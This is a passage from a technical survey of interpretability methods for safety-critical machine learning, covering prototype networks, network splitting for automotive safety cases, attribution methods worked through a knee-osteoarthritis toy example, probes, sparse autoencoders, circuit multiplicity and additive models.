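### What people can do with the matches

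*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies with 50 participants each. In one task, people saw a bird photograph, a prediction and its explanation, but no species names, and judged whether the prediction was right. With ProtoPNet, which is designed to be interpretable, they believed 73.2% of the correct predictions and 53.6% of the wrong ones. With Grad-CAM, a post hoc heat map, they believed 72.4% and 67.2%. In a harder task, people saw explanations for four candidate species and had to pick the correct one. When the model had classified the photograph correctly, they picked the right species 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 71.2% with Grad-CAM, compared with 25% for guessing. ProtoPNet therefore had no consistent advantage over Grad-CAM. The comparison is rough, because Kim and colleagues built a separate display for each method and simplified ProtoPNet's considerably.

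They also asked people to rate how similar the matched patches were. For ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree, the correlation between human ratings and the model's scores was 0.06.

In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) separately tested three things that the slogan "this looks like that" combines. They asked online workers whether a prototype showed a sensible part of the subject, whether a prototype and its match showed the same thing, and which class the model would choose based on its ten strongest matches. The photographs showed birds, cars, cats, dogs, and wild relatives of cats and dogs.

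| Model | Prototype acceptable | Match acceptable | Decision predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |

TesNet forces the prototypes of a class to differ from one another. People nearly always found its prototypes sensible but rejected more than half of its matches. ProtoPNet's 96% is compatible with its 40% because the workers saw a class number and a relative score beside each match, so they could work out the decision without judging the pictures. The prediction test also included only photographs for which the ten strongest prototypes reproduced the full model's decision. For ProtoPool, which shares its prototypes among classes, the top ten reproduced that decision only 12% of the time on the bird data.

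Ten matches may also leave out a lot. Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond $L_2$*, calculated how many prototypes a person must see before the prediction is certain. Their simplest method lists prototypes from the strongest match downwards. No unlisted prototype can score higher than the last one listed, which limits how much the rest could add to any class. The list is long enough once no other class could win, even in the worst case. On the bird data, ProtoPNet needed 314 prototypes on average and PIP-Net, a later design, needed 18. PIP-Net's weights are never negative and are mostly zero, so few prototypes can affect any one class. PIP-Net's accuracy was 82.7%, against 83.9% for ProtoPNet. The guarantee covers the step from scores to class, so it would hold even if every match looked wrong.

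### Repairs since 2020

*This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) surveys 53 papers on these models, 42 of them about images. A common complaint is that a match does not show whether colour, shape or texture made the patches similar. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) explains each learned prototype after training, which adds a post hoc explanation to an intrinsic one. Later designs display several patches for each prototype or learn colour separately from shape and texture. Another fix adds a loss that makes the displayed region agree with the region that drives the score. In ProtoPDebug, people mark misleading prototypes and further training suppresses them.

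The strongest practical argument for prototypes is that people can sometimes see a shortcut, and this last repair relies on it. Elhadri and colleagues describe a PIP-Net trained to classify skin lesions, in which one prototype was a coloured patch that appeared only in photographs of benign lesions. Anyone who looks through the prototypes can spot that patch and remove it. Compression marks are harder to spot because no patch visibly consists of them. PIP-Net also partly implements the second design choice, since it can abstain when no prototype matches well, but a network that maps a strange image close to a prototype would still give an answer.

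More recent results are mixed. *Tell me why* (2025) learns prototypes on top of large pretrained vision models, and its user study sampled 50 images for each of 77 prototypes. On average, 86% of a prototype's images fell into a single category, such as "breast" or "beak", but one prototype responded to text in the picture, such as a photographer's signature. *EPIC* (2025) adds prototype explanations to trained networks, but people in its user study still had trouble recognising wrong predictions. *ProtoSSL* (2026) tested prototypes of heart traces, and evaluators preferred those from the slightly less accurate of two models. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) reports matches that are 17% closer on average than those of the best earlier method, but it used two automatic measures meant to approximate human judgement of visual similarity and had no people judge the matches.

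Prototype networks have become more consistent and more compact since 2021, but the evidence that they help people catch errors is still weak. Elhadri and colleagues found no work in their collection that solved the problems of safe use in practice. They also mention that repeated training runs produce different prototypes, which complicates the approval of retrained models.

### Cutting a trained network at readable points

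A designer can also start with a trained network and look for places to divide it. *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation* (Schwalbe and Schels, 2020) proposes this for pedestrian detection in cars. Schwalbe and Schels both worked at Continental, a car parts supplier.

Engineers first look for a direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to each concept, as in the retrofitted bottlenecks described earlier. They then delete connections with small weights, which leaves fewer paths through the network. Next, they work out which remaining parts compute the concepts and which use them, and split the network between the two. If accuracy has dropped, they retrain the pieces. They can then test each piece separately and divide it again if it is still too complex.

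In a self-driving car, one part of the model might turn the camera image into scores for heads, legs and pedestrians, and another might use those scores to plan the car's path. Engineers could test the first part on labelled images and the second on made-up scenes, which need no camera.

Engineers can also use the concepts to write rules. Schwalbe and Schels suggest plausibility rules, such as "a head usually belongs to a pedestrian", and safety rules, such as keeping a safe distance from obstacles. To verify a rule formally, engineers state it as a condition on the network's outputs. For example, they might require that every image within a small distance of a given one has a pedestrian score above 0.5 if its head score is above 0.9. A solver then tries to prove this for all those images at once or to find a counterexample. Engineers can add counterexamples to the training data or change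 the loss to penalise violations.

A proof of this kind covers less than the English sentence. "Usually" allows for exceptions such as statues and posters, but the formal condition does not. The proof also doesn't check whether the head scores are correct. A network that never gives a high head score would satisfy the rule even if it missed every pedestrian, so the rule is useful only alongside tests of the head score.

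### Where the pieces fit in a safety argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Schwalbe and Schels draw theirs in goal structuring notation, a type of diagram that divides each goal into smaller ones until some piece of evidence can support each of them directly. Their top goal is that the system is acceptably safe to operate. They argue for it hazard by hazard, and for each hazard they consider the network faults that could cause it. In simplified form, the goals below that are:

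- Developers followed the applicable standard. Splitting up an overly complex network supports this goal.
- Safety mechanisms prevent, detect or mitigate the faults that remain.
- The probability of a systematic fault in the network is low, because:
  - the network performs safely on a representative test set;
  - it is robust to relevant changes in the input;
  - it uses the right concepts and relations. Concept analysis supports the part about concepts. Extracted rules and formal verification support the part about relations.

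The argument for the last branch is that there are too many possible camera images to rely on testing alone. Examining the network's concepts might also expose a shortcut present in both the training and test sets, as in the JPEG experiment. The diagram shows what evidence a developer would need, but it does not establish that the evidence exists or is strong enough, and most of its branches are still a plan.

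### The traffic-sign experiment

Schwalbe and Schels tested only the concept-finding step. They trained a small network to 98.2% accuracy on 48-by-48-pixel images of 15 classes of German traffic signs. They then searched the output of the network's third convolutional layer for the digits on speed-limit signs, and published results for the digit "3".

An earlier method examined one position in the layer at a time. That did not work here because a single position covered too little of the image, and the lower half of a 3 looks just like the lower half of a 5. Schwalbe and Schels instead used a window of 3 by 4 positions. They measured success by intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area the two cover. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. The table gives averages over ten runs for three of the training losses they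 compared. "Pretrained" means that the digit detector first learned to distinguish windows with a 3 from windows without one.

| Training loss | Pretrained | Not pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Binary cross-entropy | 0.473 | 0.094 |
| Mean squared error | 0.423 | 0.025 |
| Overlap itself | 0.264 | 0.325 |

If the two regions are the same size, the best score, 0.473, means that they share about 64% of their area. So the layer contains information about where the 3 is, but how much of it the engineers find depends heavily on their method. From a score of 0.025, they could easily have concluded that the network had no such concept. They also found that they could set more than half of the detector's weights to zero without making it worse, which suggests that the concept occupies a fairly small part of the layer.

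This is very little evidence for the whole proposal. It covers one digit in one small network, on signs that all look nearly alike, and a printed digit is a far easier concept than a pedestrian's head half hidden by a parked car. Schwalbe and Schels did not prune or split the network or verify any rules. Being able to detect a 3 also does not prove that the later layers use it to recognise the sign.

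### What separate tests miss

Even if every piece passes its own tests, the assembled system can fail in ways that those tests do not cover.

Testing parts separately does not show whether their errors are correlated. Suppose two pedestrian detectors each miss 1% of pedestrians in separate tests, and the car brakes if either one detects a pedestrian. If their errors are independent, the car misses one pedestrian in 10,000. If both detectors were trained on the same daytime photographs and miss the same dark figures, the car misses one in 100.

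Errors also build up along a chain. In the independently trained bird model of Koh and colleagues, a concept error rate of only 3.4% meant almost four wrong concepts per bird, and the model misidentified the species of about a quarter of the birds. In a car, errors also feed back, because a slightly wrong steering command changes what the camera sees next. After several such commands, the car may be in a position that the training data never included.

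The interface between two pieces can be at fault even when both meet their specifications. The label predictor in that bird model was trained on true concepts but had to work with predicted ones. Leakage makes this worse when a network has been cut in two, because the next piece may have learned to rely on other information in the "head" score, such as the lighting. Engineers who test that piece with clean, made-up head scores are then testing it on inputs it will never receive on the road.

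A 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows what an interface failure can look like. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, so a test of detection alone would have counted her as detected. But the software kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and with each change it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path.

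Because of these failures, developers need to test the assembled system as well as its parts. In Schwalbe and Schels's diagram, the representative test set has to serve as the test of the whole system, so developers need to run it after they have split and retrained the network.

### Modular and end-to-end driving

A modular driving system has separate components for detecting objects, tracking them, predicting their movements and planning a path. Engineers can replay a near miss, see that the tracker lost a cyclist, and fix the tracker. They can also check a planned path against a rule about safe distances. But each component passes on only what its interface allows. If the detector outputs only a box labelled "pedestrian", the planner cannot use the fact that the person is looking at a phone. Developers also tend to optimise each component for its own score, and a gain in average detection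 accuracy may not improve detection of the few objects that matter to the drive.

An end-to-end driving system uses a single network that learns to turn sensor data into a path or a steering command. Training can preserve whatever information helps the driving, because no hand-designed interface discards it. But engineers have no intermediate output to test, so they have to test the whole system in a very large number of situations, and the rare ones are the hardest to collect.

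Some designs combine the two by training all the stages together while still displaying detected objects and predicted movements. If the planner works only from the displayed objects, correcting one of them changes the path. If it also receives the internal vectors from which the display is drawn, those vectors are a residual channel, and the car may steer by something the display does not show. Engineers can check for this with the causal test described earlier, by removing an object from the display and seeing whether the planned path changes.

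### What the standards ask for

ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018), the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. Developers rate each hazard by how severe it is, how often the situation occurs and how well a driver could control it. They derive safety requirements from the ratings, then test the software units and their integration. Schwalbe and Schels argue that the standard's recommended methods are not enough for neural networks, whose systematic faults are hard to detect. A network that misreads a sign may also be running exactly as programmed, and a companion standard, ISO 21448 (2022), covers hazards that arise without a malfunction because a function does not perform well enough.

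ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals specifically with artificial intelligence in road vehicles. As a publicly available specification, it has less standing than a full international standard. It covers safety requirements for AI components, the quality and completeness of data, design measures that limit the effects of errors, and verification and validation. Developers combine this evidence in an assurance argument, much as in the diagram above.

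In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued the second version of its guidance on machine learning, for systems that assist people or work in a team with them. Its central idea is learning assurance, which requires applicants to document and check their requirements, data and training process, verify the trained model, and verify it again in the form that will run on the aircraft. EASA also expects explanations suited to the people who need them, and monitoring of whether the system is still operating in the conditions it was designed for. In November 2025, the agency put draft specifications for trustworthy AI out for consultation.

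None of these documents requires a readable architecture. A manufacturer could offer prototypes or concept tests as part of its evidence, but would still have to show that the integrated system is safe.

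## Explaining a finished model and testing the explanation

A manufacturer that keeps an opaque network can still submit an explanation of it as evidence, but researchers disagree about what such an explanation is worth. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes an intrinsic camp, which believes that people can explain only models designed to be explained, and a post hoc camp, which believes that people can explain opaque models too, though it may be very hard.

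Post hoc methods differ in scope. *Interpretability techniques*, Ward's University of York guidance on assuring autonomous systems, distinguishes global methods, which approximate a whole model with a simpler one, from local methods, which explain a single decision. The attribution methods below are local. Probes and sparse autoencoders instead examine the network's internals.

A toy model with two inputs is enough to work through the local methods in full. Suppose a clinic has an opaque model that estimates the probability of osteoarthritis from two facts in a patient's record:

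| | No obesity | Obesity |
|---|---|---|
| No old knee injury | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Old knee injury | 0.30 | 0.80 |

A patient has both, so the model outputs 0.80. Her doctor asks how much each fact contributed.

### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a simple model to an opaque model's predictions near a single input.

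1. Make many variants of the input by switching features off. For an image this means greying out regions, and for a text it means deleting words.
2. Run the opaque model $f$ on every variant $z$.
3. Give each variant a weight that falls with its distance from the original input $x$, usually $\pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$.
4. Find the simple model $g$, usually a linear one, that minimises

$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g),$$

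where $\Omega$ penalises complexity, for instance by limiting the number of features with non-zero weights.

The patient has only three variants. If switching one fact off gives a weight of 1/4 and switching both off gives 1/16, the best linear fit (with no complexity penalty) is

$$g = -0.156 + 0.52 \times \text{injury} + 0.42 \times \text{obesity}.$$

This gives 0.784 for the patient, close to the true 0.80. For someone with neither condition it gives −0.156, which is not a possible probability. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes two fixes. One fits the line to the model's scores before they are converted to probabilities, and the other squashes the line's output into the range from 0 to 1. With either fix, the weights are no longer the changes in probability that the doctor wanted to know.

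The weights also depend on $\sigma$, the width of the neighbourhood. If all four combinations count equally, injury gets 0.40 and obesity 0.30. If combinations close to the patient count for nearly all of the fit, the two weights approach 0.60 and 0.50. A LIME weight is the slope of a line fitted to a few of the model's outputs, though it is easily mistaken for a weight inside the model. A line cannot express that injury and obesity add far more together than they do separately.

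Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee brought several attribution methods together under this idea in 2017, under the name SHAP. The method adds the features one at a time, records how much each changes the output, and averages over every possible order. Starting from a patient with neither condition:

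- If injury comes first, it raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.30, and obesity then raises it to 0.80. Injury adds 0.20 and obesity 0.50.
- If obesity comes first, it raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.20, and injury then raises it to 0.80. Obesity adds 0.10 and injury 0.60.

The Shapley value of injury is $(0.20 + 0.60)/2 = 0.40$ and that of obesity is $(0.50 + 0.10)/2 = 0.30$. They add up to 0.70, the difference between 0.80 and 0.10. This property, called completeness, is a large part of the method's appeal. But the number of feature combinations doubles with each added feature and exceeds a billion at 30 features, so software has to estimate the values from a sample or exploit the structure of the model.

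Without the injury, the probability would fall by 0.60, to 0.20, though a doctor might read the injury's value of 0.40 as the size of that drop. The value also depends on the starting point. Suppose half of all patients have an old injury and half are obese, independently of each other, and the calculation replaces a missing fact by averaging over these patients. The starting probability is then 0.35, and the same calculation gives injury 0.25 and obesity 0.20. Some versions instead average only over patients who share the facts already added. An input that the model does not use can then get credit because it is correlated with one that the model does use.

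Gradient attribution suits inputs that vary continuously, such as pixels. It differentiates the output with respect to each pixel and displays the sizes of the derivatives as a heat map. Each derivative measures how strongly the output reacts to a tiny change in that pixel, but people often mistake it for the pixel's contribution. Suppose a network computes a spur signal $\min(a + b, 1)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of two bone spurs in an X-ray. If both equal 1, a small change in either leaves the signal at 1, so both gradients are 0, even though deleting both spurs would reduce the signal to 0. Integrated gradients, a later method, averages each input's gradient along a straight path from a reference image to the real one and multiplies the average by the change in that input. If the reference has no spurs, each gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second,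 so each spur gets an attribution of 0.5.

### Tests that attributions have failed

All the figures for the patient in the toy example are correct answers to different questions:

| What the number measures | Injury | Obesity |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in probability if only this fact changes | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| LIME weight with the neighbourhood used above | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Shapley value, starting from neither condition | 0.40 | 0.30 |
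| Shapley value, starting from the average patient | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Here the methods at least agree that injury matters more. Krishna and colleagues (2022) compared popular attribution methods on real models and found that the methods often disagree even about which features are most important. When two explanations conflict, a user has no simple way to tell which to believe, because nobody knows the correct one.

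One basic check is whether the explanation depends on what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained image network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the heat maps before and after. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from guided backpropagation, a popular variant that produces crisp outlines, hardly changed when the upper layers became random. These maps mostly trace the edges in the picture, which is presumably why they look convincing. Passing this check shows that a method responds to the weights, but is far from enough to show that its explanations are faithful.

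Slack and colleagues (2020) showed that a developer can deliberately make LIME and SHAP produce misleading explanations. Both methods query the model on artificial variants of an input, which often look unlike real data. A lender could therefore build a classifier that discriminates by race against real applicants but applies a harmless rule to inputs that look artificial. The explanations would then tend to reflect the harmless rule. Honest developers face a milder version of this problem. A knee network may react oddly to an X-ray with a grey square in it, and the explanation is then based on those reactions.

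*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2024) proves a more general limit. The theorems cover methods, such as SHAP and integrated gradients, that satisfy completeness and linearity (the attribution for a sum of two models is the sum of their attributions). For sufficiently flexible classes of model, these methods can be no better than random guessing at questions such as whether a small increase in a feature would raise the output.

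A model with one feature shows why. If it outputs 0.80 for this patient and 0.35 on average, completeness fixes the feature's Shapley value at the difference, 0.45. The value is the same whether the model's curve is rising or falling as it passes through 0.80, so the attribution cannot reveal the direction. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on inputs that answer it. In the toy example, one extra run with the injury removed gives the doctor her answer, 0.60. I think this is the most useful practical lesson of the attribution literature, though it requires users to know what they want to ask.

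### What a probe can find

A researcher can use a linear probe to check whether a network that reads knee X-rays represents the make of the scanner. She runs X-rays labelled with the scanner's make through the network, records the activity vector $h$ at one layer, and trains a linear classifier $w \cdot h + b$ to predict the make. High accuracy means a linear function can decode the make from that layer.

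A probe that can identify the scanner's make from a layer does not show that the network uses the make. Suppose the layer has two units, one for spurs and one for the scanner's make, and the next layer multiplies the spur unit by 1 and the scanner unit by 0. A probe could identify the make perfectly, but changing the scanner unit would not change any diagnosis.

Probes can even succeed on an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" brain regions because they had not corrected for running thousands of statistical tests. The paper reports a similar experiment on BERT, a language model, with random weights. Given 300 sentences from film reviews, a probe on the layers still predicted with some success whether a sentence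 was positive. Random weights preserve some of the information in a sentence, and the probe learns from its labels how to use it.

Researchers can correct for this by running the same probe on the trained network and on a copy with random weights, then reporting the difference. In the paper's tests, this comparison removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. To find out whether the network uses the information the probe detects, researchers have to remove it from the network's activity and see whether the outputs change.

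### Rewriting activity as sparse features

A researcher using a probe has to choose the concept in advance, while a sparse autoencoder can be used to look for concepts without labels. Single units in a network often respond to several unrelated things, possibly because the network stores more features than it has units by representing them as overlapping directions in its activity. The autoencoder is a small second network trained to find such directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure.

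1. Record the activity vector $h$ at one place in the network over a large body of text.
2. An encoder turns $h$ into a much longer list of numbers $z$, most of them zero. Each number is the strength of one feature.
3. A decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction, a vector of length 1, and adds up the results to get a reconstruction $\hat h$.
4. Training minimises $\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$, so that $\hat h$ is close to $h$ while few features are active.
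5. Researchers, or another language model, look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give it a name.

With the penalty in step 4, the loss for a single feature of true strength $a$ is $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$. This is smallest at $z = a - \lambda/2$, so the reported strength $z$ is always too low. Newer designs avoid this by keeping a fixed number of the strongest features and setting the rest to zero.

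Feature absorption is harder to avoid. Suppose the activity for the word "short" is $(1, 1)$, where the first coordinate means "starts with S" and the second covers everything else about the word. Two separate features would reconstruct it with a strength of 1 each, at a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single feature for "short" that points along the diagonal reconstructs it just as well with a strength of 1.41, at a penalty of $1.41\lambda$. Training therefore favours the single feature, and the "starts with S" feature does not activate on "short". Anyone using that feature to detect words that start with S would miss such cases.

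Training ensures only that a few features at a time can reconstruct the network's activity, not that the network computes with those features, though people often assume it does. Barez and colleagues report that retraining the same autoencoder with a different random seed often recovers fewer than half the features, although frequent and semantically clear ones tend to be more stable. Heap and colleagues (2025) found apparently interpretable features in language models with random weights, so a feature that looks meaningful is weak evidence of a learned mechanism.

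A stricter test is to run the model on the features. Researchers did this with cross-layer transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders. These transcoders are trained to imitate the network's MLP blocks, the parts between its attention steps. When they replaced every MLP block in an 18-layer model, the top prediction matched the original model's on only about 50% of prompts. The researchers could get an exact match on a given prompt only by copying the attention patterns from the original run and adding corrections for what the features missed. Those corrections work much like a residual channel, and an explanation that leaves them out may omit part of the reason for the answer.

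### Several explanations that fit equally well

Even a perfect match would not settle how the network works if other explanations matched too. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this on networks so small that the researchers could list almost every explanation. They trained one with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. An algorithm can compute this as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", among other ways. They asked which of these the network used, and where in the network it was computed.

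They first looked for circuits, meaning subnetworks that produce the behaviour on their own, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read the units of each circuit as logic gates. On average, 536 readings fitted each circuit, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for units that could stand for the intermediate steps. A match counted as perfect if changing a step in the algorithm always had the same effect as the corresponding change in the network. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

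As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, presumably because it left less spare capacity. XOR has only four possible inputs, so an explanation has few cases to get right, and little can be inferred from the exact counts about language models. But the researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers alone of a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s.

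Nobody can list every explanation of a real language model, but researchers can check whether a method keeps finding the same one. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) searched for circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama with a billion parameters, on three simple tasks such as choosing the verb form that agrees with a noun. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. When they resampled the examples and repeated the search, the average overlap was 0.56, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. With entirely new examples of the same kind, the overlap was 0.79.

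The choice of settings mattered more. On a task about choosing a later year, two configurations produced circuits that each gave a different output from the full model on about 20% of inputs, but shared less than a tenth of their connections. The three researchers suggest 0.8 as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable. They also note that instability does not prove that several explanations are equally valid, because some of it may be noise that better estimates would remove. Many of these circuits had only 10 to 30 connections, so a few borderline connections could lower the overlap substantially.

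Such differences would matter if companies filed circuits with regulators. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the system's general logic. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) analysed how GPT-2 small identifies who receives something in a sentence, using 15,840 combinations of settings from published software. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and a fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement for such documentation. Two statements chosen at random differed 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common placed it in the late layers.

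Requiring everyone to use the same evaluation metric only reduced the disagreement to 59%. When Mahale reduced the statement to "early", "middle" or "late" and compared only circuits of the same size, the disagreement was still 27%, compared with 38% for random circuits. This is a single-author preprint on one small model and one task. Real analysts would probably choose from a narrower range of settings than the whole grid, so I expect them to disagree less than 73% of the time, though even a much lower rate would be a problem for a regulator.

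If two explanations both predict what an intervention will do, I think an engineer who wants to change a known behaviour can use either. The choice matters more for a hospital that wants to know how a network will react to a new scanner, because explanations that agree on every tested input can disagree on the next one. Researchers also lack an agreed measure of how much an explanation covers. The review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) suggests something like the $R^2$ of regression, which would measure the share of the variation that a circuit accounts for.

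### The case for explaining afterwards

Post hoc methods work on models already in use, and none of these results removes that practical advantage. Madsen and colleagues point out that many companies lack the expertise to build a custom readable model and choose off-the-shelf networks instead. Explaining such a network does not reduce its accuracy, as Lipton noted, whereas a readable replacement might be less accurate. A hospital that bought its knee model from a supplier may have no option except post hoc explanation.

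An explanation can also be useful before it has been shown to be faithful, if people treat it as a hypothesis. In drug discovery, an attribution method may mark a stretch of DNA as important for producing a protein, which a laboratory experiment can then test. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a hiring model for which an explanation marks "Woman" in "Member of Woman's Chess Club" as important. People can check this without trusting the explanation method by deleting the word and running the model again to see whether the recommendation changes.

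In an early demonstration, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to separate wolves from huskies, using photographs in which only the wolves had snow behind them. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 of 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Snow is easy to see once a heat map marks it, but a 2021 study by Adebayo and colleagues found that post hoc explanations may be ineffective when people do not already know which shortcut to look for, as would be the case with compression marks.

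Intervening on the network itself provides stronger evidence. Barez and colleagues list three tests for a sparse-autoencoder feature, which also work for a direction found by a probe. Removing the feature should remove the concept from the model's behaviour (necessity), activating it alone should produce the behaviour (sufficiency), and changing it should not affect other concepts (specificity). For the knee network, an engineer could erase the scanner direction and see whether any diagnoses change. If many do, the network was probably using information about the scanner, regardless of what the heat maps showed.

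A negative result is harder to interpret. Networks often have several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour, and when researchers disable one, another may compensate. The engineer might therefore erase one scanner direction, see no change, and wrongly conclude that the scanner doesn't matter. An intervention can also push the network into a state it never reaches by itself and activate a pathway that is normally dormant. Both problems are reasons to run several kinds of intervention and to compare each with the same intervention on a random direction.

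### Training a model so that its explanations can be tested

Madsen and colleagues think neither intrinsic nor post hoc interpretability has had many successes. Other intrinsically interpretable designs now face doubts like those about attention, and the post hoc literature alternates between new methods and refutations of them. Madsen and colleagues describe three approaches that keep a general-purpose architecture but train it with explanation in mind.

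One approach is to train the model so that an explanation method becomes faithful. For instance, a selector picks a few words from a text as the explanation, and a predictor has to answer from those words alone. But if the two are trained together, the selector can leak the answer through a code in its choice of words, for example by picking "the" from every negative review and "a" from every positive one. Jethani and colleagues (2021) proposed training the predictor separately so that it cannot learn the code. The selector may still give unfaithful explanations for inputs unlike the training data.

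Another approach is to have the model explain itself in words, as chatbots already do. Madsen and colleagues consider this dangerous at present, because such models learn from people's ideas of a good explanation, and people do not know how the model works either. In 2024, they knew of no way to make these explanations faithful. Results since then are mixed. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which language models sometimes detected a concept that researchers had injected into their activity. In another experiment, models predicted their own sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of their output, no better than they predicted other models' temperatures.

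The approach with the clearest test makes faithfulness measurable. It builds on the erasure metric, which assumes that hiding the words or pixels an explanation identifies as important should change the prediction more than hiding others. An ordinary network's prediction may change only because the network has never seen inputs with missing parts, which makes the result ambiguous. Developers can address this by also hiding random parts of the input during training, so that the model learns to predict from what remains. They can then score any attribution method by erasure, or search directly for the explanation with the highest score. Researchers have done this with the language models RoBERTa and GPT-2 without changing their architecture.

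Erasure still has trouble with redundancy. In the earlier example with the signal $\min(a + b, 1)$, hiding either spur leaves the signal at 1, so each looks unimportant unless someone hides both. Developers therefore have to test groups of inputs, and the number of possible groups grows very quickly with the number of inputs.

A 2026 method applies a similar idea to sparse autoencoders. As Barez and colleagues describe it, the method fine-tunes a language model together with its autoencoder while keeping the feature directions at right angles to one another. Each activity vector then has only one description in terms of the features, which removes one source of the ambiguity described above. Both this method and training with hidden inputs change the model's weights, so they lose some of the convenience of post hoc explanation. A hospital that retrained its knee network in this way would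 have a new model and would need to repeat its accuracy tests before using it.

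## Additive models, rules and the price of readability

A hospital that works from patient records instead of X-rays may not need an opaque model. Records are tables whose columns, such as age and blood pressure, already have meanings, so nobody has to label concepts before training. The designer can build the model as a sum of curves or a small decision tree, and people can read either one directly.

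### A sum of curves

A generalized additive model gives each feature its own curve, reads off one value from each curve and adds them up. Many versions also include a few surfaces, each covering a selected pair of features:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + \sum_{j} s_j(x_j) + \sum_{(j,k) \in P} s_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability, $b$ is a constant, $s_j$ is the curve for feature $j$, $s_{jk}$ is the surface for features $j$ and $k$, and $P$ is the list of selected pairs. The left-hand side is the log-odds, which can take any value, so the sum never produces a probability below 0 or above 1.

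An additive model with one pair term can exactly reproduce the clinic's toy model from the discussion of LIME and SHAP, in which an old knee injury and obesity together raised the probability of osteoarthritis from 0.10 to 0.80. The additive model starts from a constant of −2.20 and adds 1.35 for injury, 0.81 for obesity and another 1.42 if the patient has both. The total for a patient with both is 1.38, which converts to a probability of 0.80. Without the pair term, the total would be −0.04 and the probability 0.49.

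These numbers are the calculation itself, so the doctor doesn't need a separate explanation. But the 1.42 is the joint contribution of injury and obesity, so the doctor can no longer tell how much injury alone contributed. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) points out a second drawback of pairs, that no single plot shows a feature's whole effect. In its example, a model of hourly bicycle rentals, a reader has to combine one curve with seven surfaces to see how the hour affects the prediction.

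An explainable boosting machine (EBM) fits the curves with very small decision trees.

1. Start with a constant prediction for everyone.
2. Take one feature and fit a small tree to the errors that remain, letting the tree split only on that feature. Add a small fraction of the tree's output to the feature's curve.
3. Do the same for the next feature, and cycle through all the features many times.
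4. Add up the trees for each feature. They all depend on that feature alone, so their sum is a single step-shaped curve.
5. Rank the possible pairs by how much each would reduce the remaining error, and fit surfaces for the best ones.

A neural additive model replaces each feature's trees with a small neural network and trains all the networks together. Nobody can read the weights, but each network has only one input, so a plot of its output over the whole range of that input shows everything it does.

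### The asthma finding

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the best-known example of a readable model exposing a fault. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, but a system that produced readable rules learned from the same data that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real because hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care had reduced their death rate. Using this pattern to send such patients home would have put them in danger.

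The researchers decided not to use the neural network, because it had probably learned the same pattern and perhaps others that nobody could see. When Caruana and colleagues later fitted an additive model with pairwise interactions to pneumonia records, asthma again lowered the predicted risk, but a doctor could see the asthma term and remove or redraw it.

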